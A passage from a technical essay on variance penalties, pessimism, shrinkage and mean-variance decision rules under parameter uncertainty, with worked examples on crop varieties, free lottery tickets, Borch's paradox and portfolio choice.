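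This shows that a penalty can improve on raw averages even when spread carries no information about quality, but not that it beats a good posterior. Someone who knew how the results arose would usually see both of an option's possible results within ten trials, and could then find its exact mean by taking their midpoint.

Variance penalties can make optimisation much harder when the options form a continuous range, because the penalised score may have several separate peaks. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) avoids this by using an adversary much like the one in the robustness argument. The adversary can reweight the n observed results but cannot move far from equal weights.

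For payoffs z_1 to z_n, write each weight as 1/n + u_j, where the changes u_j add up to zero. The adversary's limit, set by a number ρ, is that the squares of these changes add up to at most 2ρ/n². The reweighted mean differs from the sample mean by the sum of u_j(z_j − sample mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most the adversary can lower the mean is

√(2ρ × sample variance/n)

The adversary does this by changing each result's weight in proportion to how far that result is from the mean, provided no weight becomes negative. With ρ = 2, the worst-case mean is the sample mean minus two standard errors. If the original problem has a single peak, so does the worst-case version, and standard software can solve it.

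With high probability, the expected payoff of the option they select is at least as high as

the largest value of [true mean − 2√(2ρ × true variance/n)] over all options, minus a term proportional to ρ/n

This is a strong guarantee if a good option also has low variance. In three experiments, Duchi and Namkoong found that their method did better than ordinary averaging on harder problems with more variable losses. In classification tasks, it improved accuracy on rare categories while slightly reducing it on common ones. They also acknowledge that the method is less efficient in classical estimation problems where the model is correct. In those problems, the penalty introduces a bias that ordinary averaging does not have.

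### Optimists, pessimists and everyone in between

Xiao and colleagues questioned whether guarantees like these really favour pessimism. They studied a one-step choice among k options with true means between 0 and 1. Option j has n_j past results, and their noise is no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution with variance 1. Each rule scores an option as

sample mean + α/√n_j

α is negative for a pessimist, positive for an optimist, and zero for a neutral decision-maker. Its magnitude can be anything up to √(2 ln(k/δ)), the value that makes all the confidence intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

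The least-sampled option explains why all these rules are within a logarithmic factor of optimal in the worst case. If it is slightly better than the others in one problem and slightly worse in another, its few results can't reliably show which problem the decision-maker faces, so any rule must do badly on one of them. And if the confidence intervals hold, even an optimist's regret is at most four times that option's margin.

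The rules differ when some options have many more results than others. Xiao and colleagues derived an upper bound on the regret of each rule, and these bounds are small under different conditions.

| Rule | When the bound on regret is small |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | A good option has plenty of data |
| Optimistic | There is a good option, and every worse option has plenty of data |
| Neutral | A good option and every worse option have plenty of data |

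A pessimist picks an option that the records cover, while an optimist is drawn to untested ones. Pessimism therefore does better when the records cover good options and leave out bad ones, and optimism does better when they cover only bad options.

The researchers simulated 100 options, with true means spread evenly from about 0 to 1, to see whether actual regret follows the bounds. The best option supplied 30% of the data in one dataset, and the tenth-best did in another, with the other options sharing the rest equally. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret in both. In a third dataset the best option had very few results, and in a fourth the ten best did, while the remaining options had equal shares. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret in these two. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

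Xiao and colleagues then considered how often each situation might arise. Suppose m of the k options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one result each. The pessimist's regret bound is lower than the optimist's with probability at least 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of ways to choose m options out of k. This minimum is one half with two options and one well sampled, and 99.6% with ten options and five well sampled. In simulations, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule beat the other two approached 100% as the number of options grew.

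This is the most practical argument for pessimism in the paper, since a long list of options will usually include a good one with plenty of data. But the comparison leaves out shrinkage. The true means in these simulations had a variance of about 0.023, so a posterior mean would give a single noisy result a weight of only 2%. A Bayesian who knew this variance would also ignore most of the very high results from barely tested options, without needing a variance penalty.

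Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can stay within a constant factor of the best possible regret on every problem. The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two options each. A rule that leans towards one option does very well on the problem where that option is better and poorly on the other. The neutral rule balances the two risks best, but on each problem its regret is many times that of the rule that leans towards the better option. With 100 results per option and a modest lean, the ratio of the two regrets is at least 15, and it grows without limit as data accumulate.

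But a ratio can be large even when little is at stake. In that example the true means are 1 and 0, and the neutral decision-maker picks the wrong option less than once in a trillion datasets. The theorem shows that no rule is universally best under one definition, but it doesn't show that choosing the wrong rule would make decisions much worse.

Xiao and colleagues identified a criterion that does favour pessimism. They divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when you already know which option is best, which is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of results for that option. The pessimistic rule's worst ratio grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the total sample size, while the worst ratio for the neutral and optimistic rules can grow much faster.

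The proof uses two options. The best option has ever more data, while the second is worse by 0.1 and has a single result. However much data the best option has, that single result misleads a neutral decision-maker at least 46% of the time, so the expected regret is at least 0.046. The difficulty of estimating the best option's value falls towards zero, so the ratio of regret to difficulty grows without limit. A pessimist almost always makes the right choice here.

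The criterion sets a weak standard when the best option has hardly any data, which is where pessimism does worst. Suppose one option has a single result and the other has plenty of data. If the first is better by 0.1, a pessimist will almost always reject it and lose nearly the full 0.1, while the neutral decision-maker's expected regret is still about 0.046. If either option is equally likely to be the better one, the pessimist's expected regret is about 0.05, slightly more than the neutral decision-maker's.

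## Whether variance measures what should be avoided

Ambiguity aversion, fear of a wrong model and over-optimistic selection are reasons to worry that an option will turn out worse than predicted. But variance also includes the possibility that it will turn out better, so penalising variance gives some options absurd scores.

Suppose someone offers you a free ticket that pays £10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The ticket has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with a penalty of λ/2 times the variance it scores 5 − 12.5λ. Refusing it scores 0. If λ is above 0.4, refusing scores higher, even though the ticket cannot lose you anything.

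Penalising only parameter variance can still make you refuse a free chance to win. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, and you think these equally likely, all the variance comes from not knowing which coin it is. The bet's mean and standard deviation are both 5, so a standard-deviation penalty with weight k gives it a value of 5 − 5k, which is negative once k exceeds 1. With this penalty, you would refuse a free ticket whenever its chance of winning is below k²/(1 + k²), however large the prize. Even with k at 0.1, you would refuse any free ticket with less than about a 1% chance of winning.

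Under a variance penalty, a bigger prize can make the ticket look worse. At λ = 0.5, the score of the coin ticket rises until the prize reaches £4, then falls, and is negative for prizes above £8. The general rule is that a small increase in one possible payoff y, which has probability p, changes the score by

p × [1 − λ(y − mean)] per pound

Raising payoffs that are already more than 1/λ above the mean lowers an option's score. For the grower, at λ = 0.5, a penalty on parameter variance lowers variety A's score if A becomes more profitable in the cases where its true average is above 12, which make up 37% of the posterior.

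### Borch's paradox

In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that this kind of failure affects every ranking by mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, review his argument and the replies to it. They imagine someone who is indifferent between any option with mean 10 and variance 225 and any option with mean 20 and variance 625. The penalised score produces this indifference at λ = 0.05 because it gives both options 4.375.

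Two tickets that depend on the same coin toss can have exactly the means and variances above. One pays 25 for heads and the other pays 45, and both lose 5 for tails. Nobody should be indifferent between them, yet at λ = 0.06 the worse ticket scores higher after the variance penalty, by 3.25 to 1.25.

Borch showed how to construct such a pair from any two combinations of mean μ and standard deviation σ, provided that both the means and the standard deviations differ. Each ticket pays x with probability 1 − p, and they differ only in what they pay otherwise:

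x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁) / (σ₁ − σ₂)

p = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

other payoff of ticket i = μᵢ + σᵢ(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂)

The other payoffs are never equal, so one ticket is always plainly better. Borch concluded that no rational person could be indifferent between different combinations of mean and variance, and said he would warn students that the method "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

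Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far. The construction shows that nobody can reasonably be indifferent between every pair of options with the stated means and variances, but some pairs may still be equally good. They side with the economist David Baron, who replied to Borch in 1977. Baron's reply starts from the fact that expected utility depends only on mean and variance, for all distributions, if utility is quadratic and not otherwise. Such a utility function can be written as 2ay − y², and its average is

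2a × mean − mean² − variance

This utility peaks at a payoff of a and then falls. The two coin-toss tickets tie only if a is 35, halfway between 25 and 45, so the person gets no more utility from 45 than from 25. The paradox disappears if no option can pay more than a. Excluding only options whose mean is above a isn't enough, because a single payoff above a can bring the paradox back. Johnstone and Lindley admit that this restriction rules out options with high payoffs, which may be the ones that interest a decision-maker most.

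The penalised score lacks the mean² term, so it also breaks Buridan's axiom, the rule that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind if chance picks one of them. At λ = 0.05, the two tickets each score 4.375. A random choice between them has a mean of 15 and a variance of 450, of which 25 comes from the difference between the two means, so it scores only 3.75.

These problems don't arise if every prediction is normal, because a normal distribution with a larger variance always has a worse lower tail. But a random mixture of two normal distributions generally isn't normal. Baron answered that investors can ignore such mixtures, since anyone risk-averse would rather split their money between two assets than let chance choose one. That argument doesn't cover mixtures the investor didn't create, such as shares in a company whose prospects depend on a lawsuit.

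In 1969 Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed fixing this by discarding dominated options before comparing means and variances. An option is dominated if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a better chance of reaching some. This rules out refusing the free ticket. But if the ticket costs a penny, refusing is no longer dominated, and at λ = 0.5 you would again refuse an even chance of £10.

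### How well mean and variance approximate utility

Harry Markowitz, who introduced mean-variance portfolio choice in 1952, defended it as an approximation to expected utility. On this view, the method works if a careful choice based on mean and variance comes close to maximising expected utility. In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014), he calls it a common mistake to think that the method requires normal returns or quadratic utility.

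In 1979, Levy and Markowitz compared average utility with its mean-variance approximation on historical returns, as Markowitz (2012) reports in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*. For logarithmic utility, the correlation between the two was 0.997 across the annual returns of 149 investment companies. It was 0.880 for the annual returns of 97 individual stocks, which are more spread out. Using monthly returns raised it to 0.995, and combining stocks into portfolios of five or six raised it to 0.998.

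The approximation was poor for very cautious investors. With exponential utility, the correlation across the investment companies fell from 0.949 at a risk-aversion coefficient of 3 to 0.855 at 5 and 0.447 at 10. Levy and Markowitz considered an investor with a coefficient of 10 "pathologically risk averse", because such a person would prefer a certain 10% return to an even chance of no return or a blank cheque.

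The 1/λ rule helps explain this pattern. With logarithmic utility, λ is about 1 when returns are fractions of wealth, so a penalised score is wrong only for returns more than 100 percentage points above the mean. When λ is 10, the score counts any return more than 10 points above the mean as partly harmful, and ordinary funds often have such years.

For someone with logarithmic utility, λ is one divided by wealth, so the λ of 0.4 per pound in the free ticket example would suit a person whose total wealth is £2.50. Someone with £100,000 would use a λ of 0.00001 and value the £10 ticket at almost £5. The penalty would mislead this person only if the prize were very large. For example, the penalty gives a score of zero to a free ticket with an even chance of £400,000, which their utility function values at about £124,000.

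So the approximation is good when λ reflects ordinary risk aversion and payoffs are small relative to wealth. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, adds that accounting for skewness gives a portfolio with essentially the same composition. But Markowitz cites work by Robert Grauer showing that the approximation may do poorly for investors who borrow heavily. The 1979 test also treated past returns as the true distribution, so it did not test how to handle parameter uncertainty. Markowitz advises adding parameter variance to noise variance and penalising the total. His evidence therefore does not support a separate, heavier penalty on parameter variance, which is where large coefficients are most common.

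### When the noise variance is unknown

The grower has so far known how much profits vary between plots. If the grower has to estimate this as well, each possible noise variance gives a different normal prediction, and averaging over them gives a Student t distribution. Its tails are heavier than a normal distribution's because the noise might be larger than it has looked so far. With vague priors and n trial plots, the distribution has ν = n − 1 degrees of freedom, and its variance is

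sample variance × (1 + 1/n) × ν/(ν − 2)

The formula applies only when ν is above 2. With four plots the predictive variance is 3.75 times the sample variance, and with three it is infinite. The posterior variance of the variety's true average is also infinite with three plots, because that posterior is a t distribution with the same n − 1 degrees of freedom. A grower who uses either penalty, with any λ above zero, will therefore prefer a variety with bad results on four plots to one with excellent results on three. A more informative prior for the noise variance would fix this, but with so few plots it would largely determine the size of the penalty.

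Exponential utility has a worse problem. Under a t distribution, the probability of a loss falls only as a power of its size, while its disutility grows exponentially. Expected utility is therefore minus infinity no matter how many trials there are. With 32 trials of variety B and λ = 0.03, the divergence comes entirely from losses of more than £100,000 on a single plot, which could never happen. The variance penalty, usually seen as an approximation to exponential utility, gives a sensible answer here.

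Power utility, the standard choice in economics, has a similar weakness. *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke, 2001) shows that small changes to the distribution or the prior can determine whether expected utility exists.

Weitzman (2005), in *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, used this sensitivity to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and a known variance of consumption growth, the standard model predicts a gap of 0.08 percentage points a year, but the actual gap was about 6 points. If investors are instead unsure of the variance, their predictions follow a t distribution, a point Weitzman also makes in the published version, *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (2007). Changing a single number in the prior can then make the predicted gap as large as one likes. That flexibility may help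 to explain share prices, but it is a drawback in a decision rule, because the choice may depend on beliefs about extreme events that the data hardly test.

*Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?* keeps expected utility finite by using more realistic priors for volatility. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, change the utility function instead. They prove that expected utility is finite for every distribution only if utility is bounded. Exponential utility meets this condition when payoffs have a floor, as consumption does at zero, so a grower whose losses are limited can still use it. However, according to Assa and Zimper (2017), in *Preferences over all random variables*, no continuous risk-averse expected utility can rank all random variables, except in trivial cases.

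### Other ways to measure the downside

Several alternatives never penalise an option for paying more. The table applies them to the free ticket, then to the same ticket with a £1 million prize. The last column gives the number of trial plots a grower with vague priors would need for a finite score.

| Rule | £10 prize | £1 million prize | Plots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −1.25 | −62.5 billion | 4 |
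| Standard-deviation penalty, k = 1.645 | −3.2 | −322,500 | 4 |
| Monotone mean-variance, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Exponential average, λ = 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.39 | No number is enough |
| Mean minus average shortfall | 2.50 | 250,000 | 3 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fifth percentile | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Monotone mean-variance preferences score a gamble as if the decision-maker could throw away part of a payoff whenever that would raise the score. At λ = 0.5, treating any prize above £4 as £4 gives the highest score, which is 1. The rule matches the ordinary score whenever no payoff is more than 1/λ above the mean. Its weakness is that increases above the cap don't raise the score, so a £10 prize and a £1 million prize count equally.

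The exponential average, which the robustness argument derived from an adversary, always gives a larger prize a higher score, though the increase soon becomes tiny as the prize grows. The rule fails under a t distribution unless losses are bounded. When they are, it keeps the consistency of expected utility.

*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* takes the mean utility and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by at most 1. The table uses money instead of utility and a multiplier of 1. The outcome is £5 below the mean half the time, so the deduction is £2.50. This rule still responds to the size of the prize, but it can't be very cautious. For a normal distribution, it deducts at most 0.4 standard deviations.

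The average of the worst 5% of outcomes (conditional value-at-risk) and the fifth percentile are both zero for the ticket. Someone who used either measure alone would be indifferent to being given the ticket and would pay nothing for it. An equally weighted average of the mean and the worst-5% score would value it at £2.50.

The percentile needs the least data, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are. Wu and colleagues note that it isn't subadditive, so combining risks can make them look worse. Suppose two independent investments each gain £1 with probability 96% and lose £100 otherwise. The fifth percentile is a gain of £1 for either one alone, but a loss of £49.50 for a portfolio with half in each. The portfolio is better when judged by the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which is a loss of £51, compared with £80 for either investment alone.

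This average can still lead people to abandon their plans when they learn something new. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) avoids this by applying the measure again at every step, using the updated posterior. In the paper's three-stage example, measuring a plan this way never gives a lower loss than applying the measure once to the total loss.

For normal posteriors, the average of the worst 5% is a lower-confidence-bound rule, like the fifth percentile, but with k at 2.06 instead of 1.645. A grower who applied either rule to the true averages would still choose B over A. Under the shortfall rule, the grower would choose A, by 7.6 to 7.2. B also scores higher under monotone mean-variance at λ = 0.5, but A's score rises from 1 under the ordinary penalty to 4.6, while B's hardly changes. A's score rises because 3.6 of the 9 deducted by the ordinary penalty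 was for the chance that A is better than expected.

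## How wrong the prior or model must be before a penalty pays

A variance penalty can raise a decision-maker's average payoff only if it offsets an error in their prior or model. Whether it does depends on the kind of error as well as its size.

### A penalty as a gloomier prior

In the grower's model, as the orthodox case noted, a penalty on parameter variance has the same effect as a lower prior mean. Write m₀ and τ² for the prior mean and variance, ȳ for the average result, and w for the weight of the prior mean in the posterior mean. The posterior variance v equals wτ², so

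w × m₀ + (1 − w) × ȳ − (λ/2) × v = w × [m₀ − (λ/2)τ²] + (1 − w) × ȳ

The shift of (λ/2)τ² in the prior mean doesn't depend on the noise or the number of results, so the equivalence holds at every sample size.

If the prior mean is too high by b, the posterior mean is too high by wb, where w is the prior's weight, and the ideal λ is 2b/τ². Suppose τ² is 4 and the prior mean is 1 too high. After one result with a noise variance of 4, the prior's weight is one half, so the right deduction is 0.5. If the noise variance is 1 instead, the weight is one fifth and the right deduction is 0.2. The posterior variances are 2 and 0.8, so a penalty of λ/2 times the variance, with λ = 0.5, gives the right deduction in both cases.

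A penalty of the wrong size can still make the estimate more accurate. The remaining error is w times the difference between b and the penalty's shift, (λ/2)τ², so the penalty helps whenever that shift is between zero and 2b. In this example, it helps for any λ between 0 and 1 and hurts for any λ above 1.

Setting λ to 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the grower's prior mean from 10 to 1. This improves decisions only if the prior mean is more than 4.5 too high. The table shows how much the grower can expect to gain by trying variety B on 32 plots before choosing, compared with planting either variety without a trial.

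| True average of new varieties | Gain with no penalty | Gain with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 (prior is right) | 2.26 | 0.83 |
| 5.5 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.26 |

A smaller error can change the best choice once the trial results are known. B is the better choice if new varieties truly average less than B's trial average of 7.75, which would make the prior mean more than 2.25 too high. An error of 2.25 corresponds to the λ of 0.125 at which the grower switches.

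Using one λ for options with different priors also assumes that the decision-maker's over-optimism grows in proportion to the prior variance. At λ = 0.5, for example, the penalty lowers a prior mean by 1 if the prior variance is 4 and by 9 if it is 36.

The lower-confidence-bound rule deducts k posterior standard deviations, which has the same effect as lowering the prior mean by kτ²/√v. This amount grows as data accumulate, so the rule doesn't correspond to any fixed error in the prior mean. At k = 1, the grower's deduction is equivalent to lowering the prior mean by 6 for the untried variety and by 18 for the one with 32 trials.

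### Priors that are too wide or too narrow

A prior can have the right mean and still be too wide. Suppose the options' true averages have a variance of 1, but the decision-maker's prior has a variance of 4, and both have a mean of 0. After seeing one result with a noise variance of 1, the decision-maker gives it a weight of 0.8, when the correct weight is 0.5. Results of 2 and −2 therefore produce estimates of 1.6 and −1.6 instead of 1 and −1.

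The first estimate should be 0.6 lower and the second 0.6 higher. A penalty with λ = 1.5 corrects the first but lowers the second to −2.2. Across all possible results, the penalty raises the mean squared error from 0.68 to 1.04, while the right prior would give 0.5.

A prior that is too narrow makes a penalty harmful for the options that look best. If the assumed prior variance is 1 and the true variance is 4, a result of 2 gives an estimate of 1 when it should give 1.6. Any deduction moves the estimate further below 1.6.

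Even someone who judges rules by their worst case may prefer shrinkage in both directions. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kurisu, 2024) considers whether to treat each of several groups when the effect of treatment may differ between them. Its rule mixes each group's estimated effect with the average estimate, which can raise or lower it, and treats the group if the result is positive. Ishihara and Kurisu assume that no group's true effect is further than κ from the average effect, and choose the mixture that minimises an upper bound on the largest expected regret. With many groups, this choice uses the average only if κ is less than about three-quarters of the standard error of the group's own estimate. They also find that the rule is robust to a wrong value of κ.

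### Shrinkage tested on repeated experiments

Companies that run many experiments can check how well shrinkage works. At Meta, teams launch product changes that do well in randomised tests and then use the same tests to estimate the benefit. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compares the raw estimates with ordinary shrinkage, which uses one prior for all experiments, and with a hybrid method that adapts the prior to each experiment.

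For an estimate e with standard error s, ordinary shrinkage towards zero with prior variance T gives e × T/(T + s²). The hybrid method replaces T with (e² + T)/4, so a larger estimate gets a wider prior. If T and s² are both 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so 1, 4 and 10 become 0.5, 2 and 5. The hybrid method shrinks the smallest of these more, to 0.33, and the other two less, to 3.24 and 9.62.

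In simulations with the right prior, the raw estimates of the selected experiments were too high on average, while ordinary shrinkage removed the bias completely. No method could be expected to do better there, and the hybrid method did worse as the noise increased, though it deteriorated more slowly than the raw estimates. Mudd and colleagues then made the prior wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong mean.** The analysis assumed that effects averaged zero when they averaged more. Ordinary shrinkage was best for small errors but became too severe as the true mean rose. The hybrid method beat the raw estimates throughout.
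- **Heavy tails.** A few effects were far larger than a normal prior allows. In the most extreme cases, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage, while the hybrid method did better than both.
- **Hidden selection.** Experiments had to succeed on two measures, but the analysis used only one. When the two true effects were closely related, ordinary shrinkage was again too severe, because success on the second measure was evidence of a larger effect on the first. It still had a lower mean squared error than the hybrid method, which had less bias.

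In all three cases, the ordinary posterior means of successful experiments were too low, so subtracting a variance penalty would have made them less accurate. The simulations didn't include a prior mean that was too high, the error that a penalty corrects.

The field test used 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. The average absolute difference from the repeat result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 for the hybrid method. Compared with the raw estimates, the hybrid method reduced the error by 21% and ordinary shrinkage reduced it by 12%. Since the repeat results were noisy too, the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger. Ordinary shrinkage pulled the estimates for the most successful experiments too far towards zero, as it had in the simulations with heavy tails.

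In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) also report that the 90% intervals had 92% coverage for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage, so the raw intervals were not overconfident in this sample. They tested accuracy but did not examine whether better estimates would have led Meta to launch different changes.

### Models that report too little uncertainty

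A variance penalty gives little protection against an overconfident model, as in the grower's single-season trials, because the model also supplies the variance. Raising λ doesn't fix this. Suppose two options each have a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 4. The first has four independent results. The second has 100 results from a single site, which the model treats as independent even though any two have a correlation of 0.25. Both sets of results average 3.

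The two averages are about equally reliable, so both options should have a posterior mean of about 2.4. The model gives 2.4 for the first option but 2.97 for the second. At λ = 0.5, the penalty takes 0.2 off the first and only 0.01 off the second. A λ of about 30 would lower the second to about 2.4, but it would also take about 12 off the first, which was already correct.

Selective reporting can cause the same trouble. A correct prior is enough when a company selects among many different product changes, but Mudd and colleagues explain that a further adjustment is necessary if a team tests one change repeatedly and uses only the tests that passed. Suppose the change does nothing, and a test passes if its estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. On average, the passing tests will overstate the effect by about 2.06 times the standard error of a single test. As passing tests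 accumulate, the reported variance and the penalty both fall towards zero, but the bias stays the same.

In *The E-Posterior*, Grünwald (2023) argues that analysts nearly always use convenient priors that don't represent their real beliefs, and that decisions based on the resulting posteriors often do substantially worse than those posteriors predict. He proposes an alternative whose bounds become loose, instead of wrong, when the prior is bad. In one version, the analyst divides the posterior probability of each parameter value by its prior probability, multiplies the ratio by the loss at that value, and takes the largest result. The usual expected loss is the average of the same products, weighted by the prior, so the largest product is at least as high.

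For example, suppose an option loses 10 in a bad state and nothing in a good one, and the data are nine times as likely in the good state. With equal prior probabilities, the expected loss is 1 and Grünwald's bound is 2. If an overconfident analyst gives the bad state a prior probability of only 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.011, but the bound falls only to 1.12. A variance penalty would shrink as the analyst's doubt shrank. But the bound holds only in a special statistical sense that Grünwald admits may sometimes be weaker than one would like.

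### What a small penalty does when data are plentiful

Large-sample results about penalties seem to conflict, and a simple production problem shows why. A firm makes x units and earns a profit of xY − x²/2, where the uncertain margin Y has mean 1 and variance 1. Mean profit is x − x²/2 and its total variance is x². The firm maximises mean profit by making 1 unit, but if it subtracts λ/2 times the total variance from mean profit, its best choice is 1/(1 + λ) units.

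At λ = 0.1, this reduces the variance by 17% and mean profit by only 0.8%. Mean profit is flat near its maximum, so a small λ lowers it by an amount proportional to λ². The variance is still sloping at that quantity, so it falls in proportion to λ. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove that this pattern holds generally when the payoff is smooth and concave in the decision. Their penalty comes from an entropy-based adversary and applies to the spread of outcomes, not to parameter variance alone.

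They also found that a penalty can slightly raise average performance on new data. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, a penalty of 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicted diagnoses, by 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%. A penalty can also lower the average, and its effect on the average disappears as the sample grows.

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. He compares optimising the average over the data with adding a penalty that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Under standard smoothness conditions, with a fixed number of decision variables, no such penalty improves the distribution of regret in large samples for anyone who wants low regret and dislikes uncertainty about its size. He also proves a Bayesian version, in which minimising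 posterior expected loss does as well as the unpenalised plug-in rule, and adding a penalty doesn't help.

In the production problem, suppose the firm knows only the average of n past margins and produces a quantity equal to that average divided by 1 + λ. The table gives its expected regret in thousandths, when the best possible mean profit is 500.

| Past margins | No penalty | λ = 1/n | λ = 1/√n | λ = 0.1 |
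|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 8.26 | 8.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 4.17 |

The firm's estimation error is about 1/√n. A penalty that shrinks faster than this soon makes no difference, and one that shrinks more slowly becomes the main source of regret. One that shrinks at the same rate adds a bias as large as the estimation error. Setting λ = 1/n does reduce regret, but only by 9% with 10 past margins and 1% with 100.

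A penalty on parameter variance with a fixed λ is one of the harmless cases. The parameter variance of the firm's profit is x²/n, so a λ of 1 on it has exactly the effect of a λ of 1/n on total variance. The penalty also works like shrinkage here, because the firm can scale its output down towards zero. It can't work like shrinkage for a grower choosing between two fixed varieties.

The two papers agree that a penalty lowers mean performance by an amount proportional to λ², but disagree about whether the variance of outcomes should count separately. Gotoh and colleagues treat lower variance as a benefit because it makes performance less sensitive to errors in the model. Lam replies that the objective should already include any dislike of risk, and that when someone uses a decision many times, the noise in the average result becomes small. In his view, a firm that maximises expected profit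 has no reason to give up 0.8% of it for a 17% cut in variance.

Lam also lists exceptions, where a penalty or shrinkage can help: when samples are small, when there are many decision variables, when the problem isn't smooth, or when someone can pool data from many similar problems. In *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024), a robust method clearly beat optimising the sample average when data were scarce, and its advantage shrank as the sample grew. But the researchers tuned the robust method's settings to give the best results on new data, so the comparison favours it too much.

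A wrong model is a more important exception, because it can leave an error that more data won't remove. Lam's result for parametric models covers wrong models, but it measures regret under the best-fitting version of the model, not under the real distribution, so it doesn't rule out a penalty that improves real payoffs.

Suppose the firm's past margins all come from good years and overstate the future margin by a proportion b. With plenty of data, the firm makes 1 + b units without a penalty and (1 + b)/(1 + λ) with one. The ideal λ is therefore b, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change it. A λ of 0.1 beats no penalty only if the data overstate the margin by more than about 5%. If the data understate the margin by 10%, the same penalty cuts output from 0.9 to 0.82 units and more than triples the regret.

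### Setting the penalty from data

Someone with a record of past forecasts can estimate λ directly. If the prior mean is too high by b, each option's posterior mean exceeds its true value by an average of b/τ² times its posterior variance. Plotting past forecast errors against posterior variance should therefore give a line through zero with a slope of λ/2. In the earlier example, average errors of 0.5 at a variance of 2 and 0.2 at a variance of 0.8 give a slope of 0.25, so λ is 0.5. Detecting the average error of 0.5 would take about 32 past options, even if the decision-maker later learned their true values exactly.

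The record should include rejected options where possible. A prior that is too wide also makes the chosen options do worse than forecast, but it makes the rejected ones do better. Someone who looks only at the chosen options can't tell the two errors apart, and may use a penalty where more shrinkage would work better.

The same records can often correct the prior itself. Mudd and colleagues estimate the prior's variance from past experiments by choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable. When all the experiments are equally noisy and the prior mean is zero, that value is the average squared estimate minus the noise variance, or zero if the difference is negative. They also recommend predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates data from the model and compares it with the real data. Suppose the grower had tried 20 earlier varieties on 32 plots each, with the same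 noise as B. Under the prior, their overall average should be 10, with a standard error of 1.4. An actual average of 5.5 would be more than three standard errors too low, and the grower could simply lower the prior mean.

When no such record exists, Gotoh and colleagues suggest using the bootstrap, which treats the available data as if they were the whole population. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and finds the best decision for it at each of several values of λ, then measures the mean and variance of each decision's payoff on the original data. The analyst repeats this many times and averages the results to see how much the mean payoff falls with each reduction in variance.

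This trade-off curve doesn't determine λ by itself. In a portfolio example, Gotoh and colleagues judged values between 2 and 5 reasonable, but the estimated mean was highest at zero, so an expected-value maximiser should choose zero there. The conventional approach of protecting against every distribution in a 90% to 99% confidence set implied values from 55 to 63, which they considered far too conservative. A confidence level measures how much uncertainty the data leave, but doesn't account for how much expected value caution gives up in the decision at hand.

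Resampling also can't reveal an error that affects all the data equally. If every trial took place in one good season, each simulated dataset will come from that season too. A grower with several seasons of trials can do better by choosing λ on some seasons and testing it on the others.

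## What portfolio experiments show

Portfolio choice is the most studied test of how to allow for parameter uncertainty, because investors routinely score portfolios by mean and variance, price records are plentiful, and average returns are very hard to estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Strategies* (Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a share with an expected return of 20% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20%. After 90 trading days, the estimate of the expected return has a standard error of about 33 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points for the volatility.

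Optimising a portfolio magnifies such errors. Suppose two funds each have an expected return 5 points above cash and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 who knew these figures would put 21% of their wealth in each. If the investor instead overestimated one fund's return by 1 point and underestimated the other's by 1 point, an ordinary error after ten years of data, they would put 188% of their wealth in the first fund and take a short position worth 145% of their wealth in the second. Because the funds are so similar, holding one and shorting the other appears to carry little risk, so the investor takes a very large position on a small, mistaken difference in expected returns.

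### Ten assets and ten years of data

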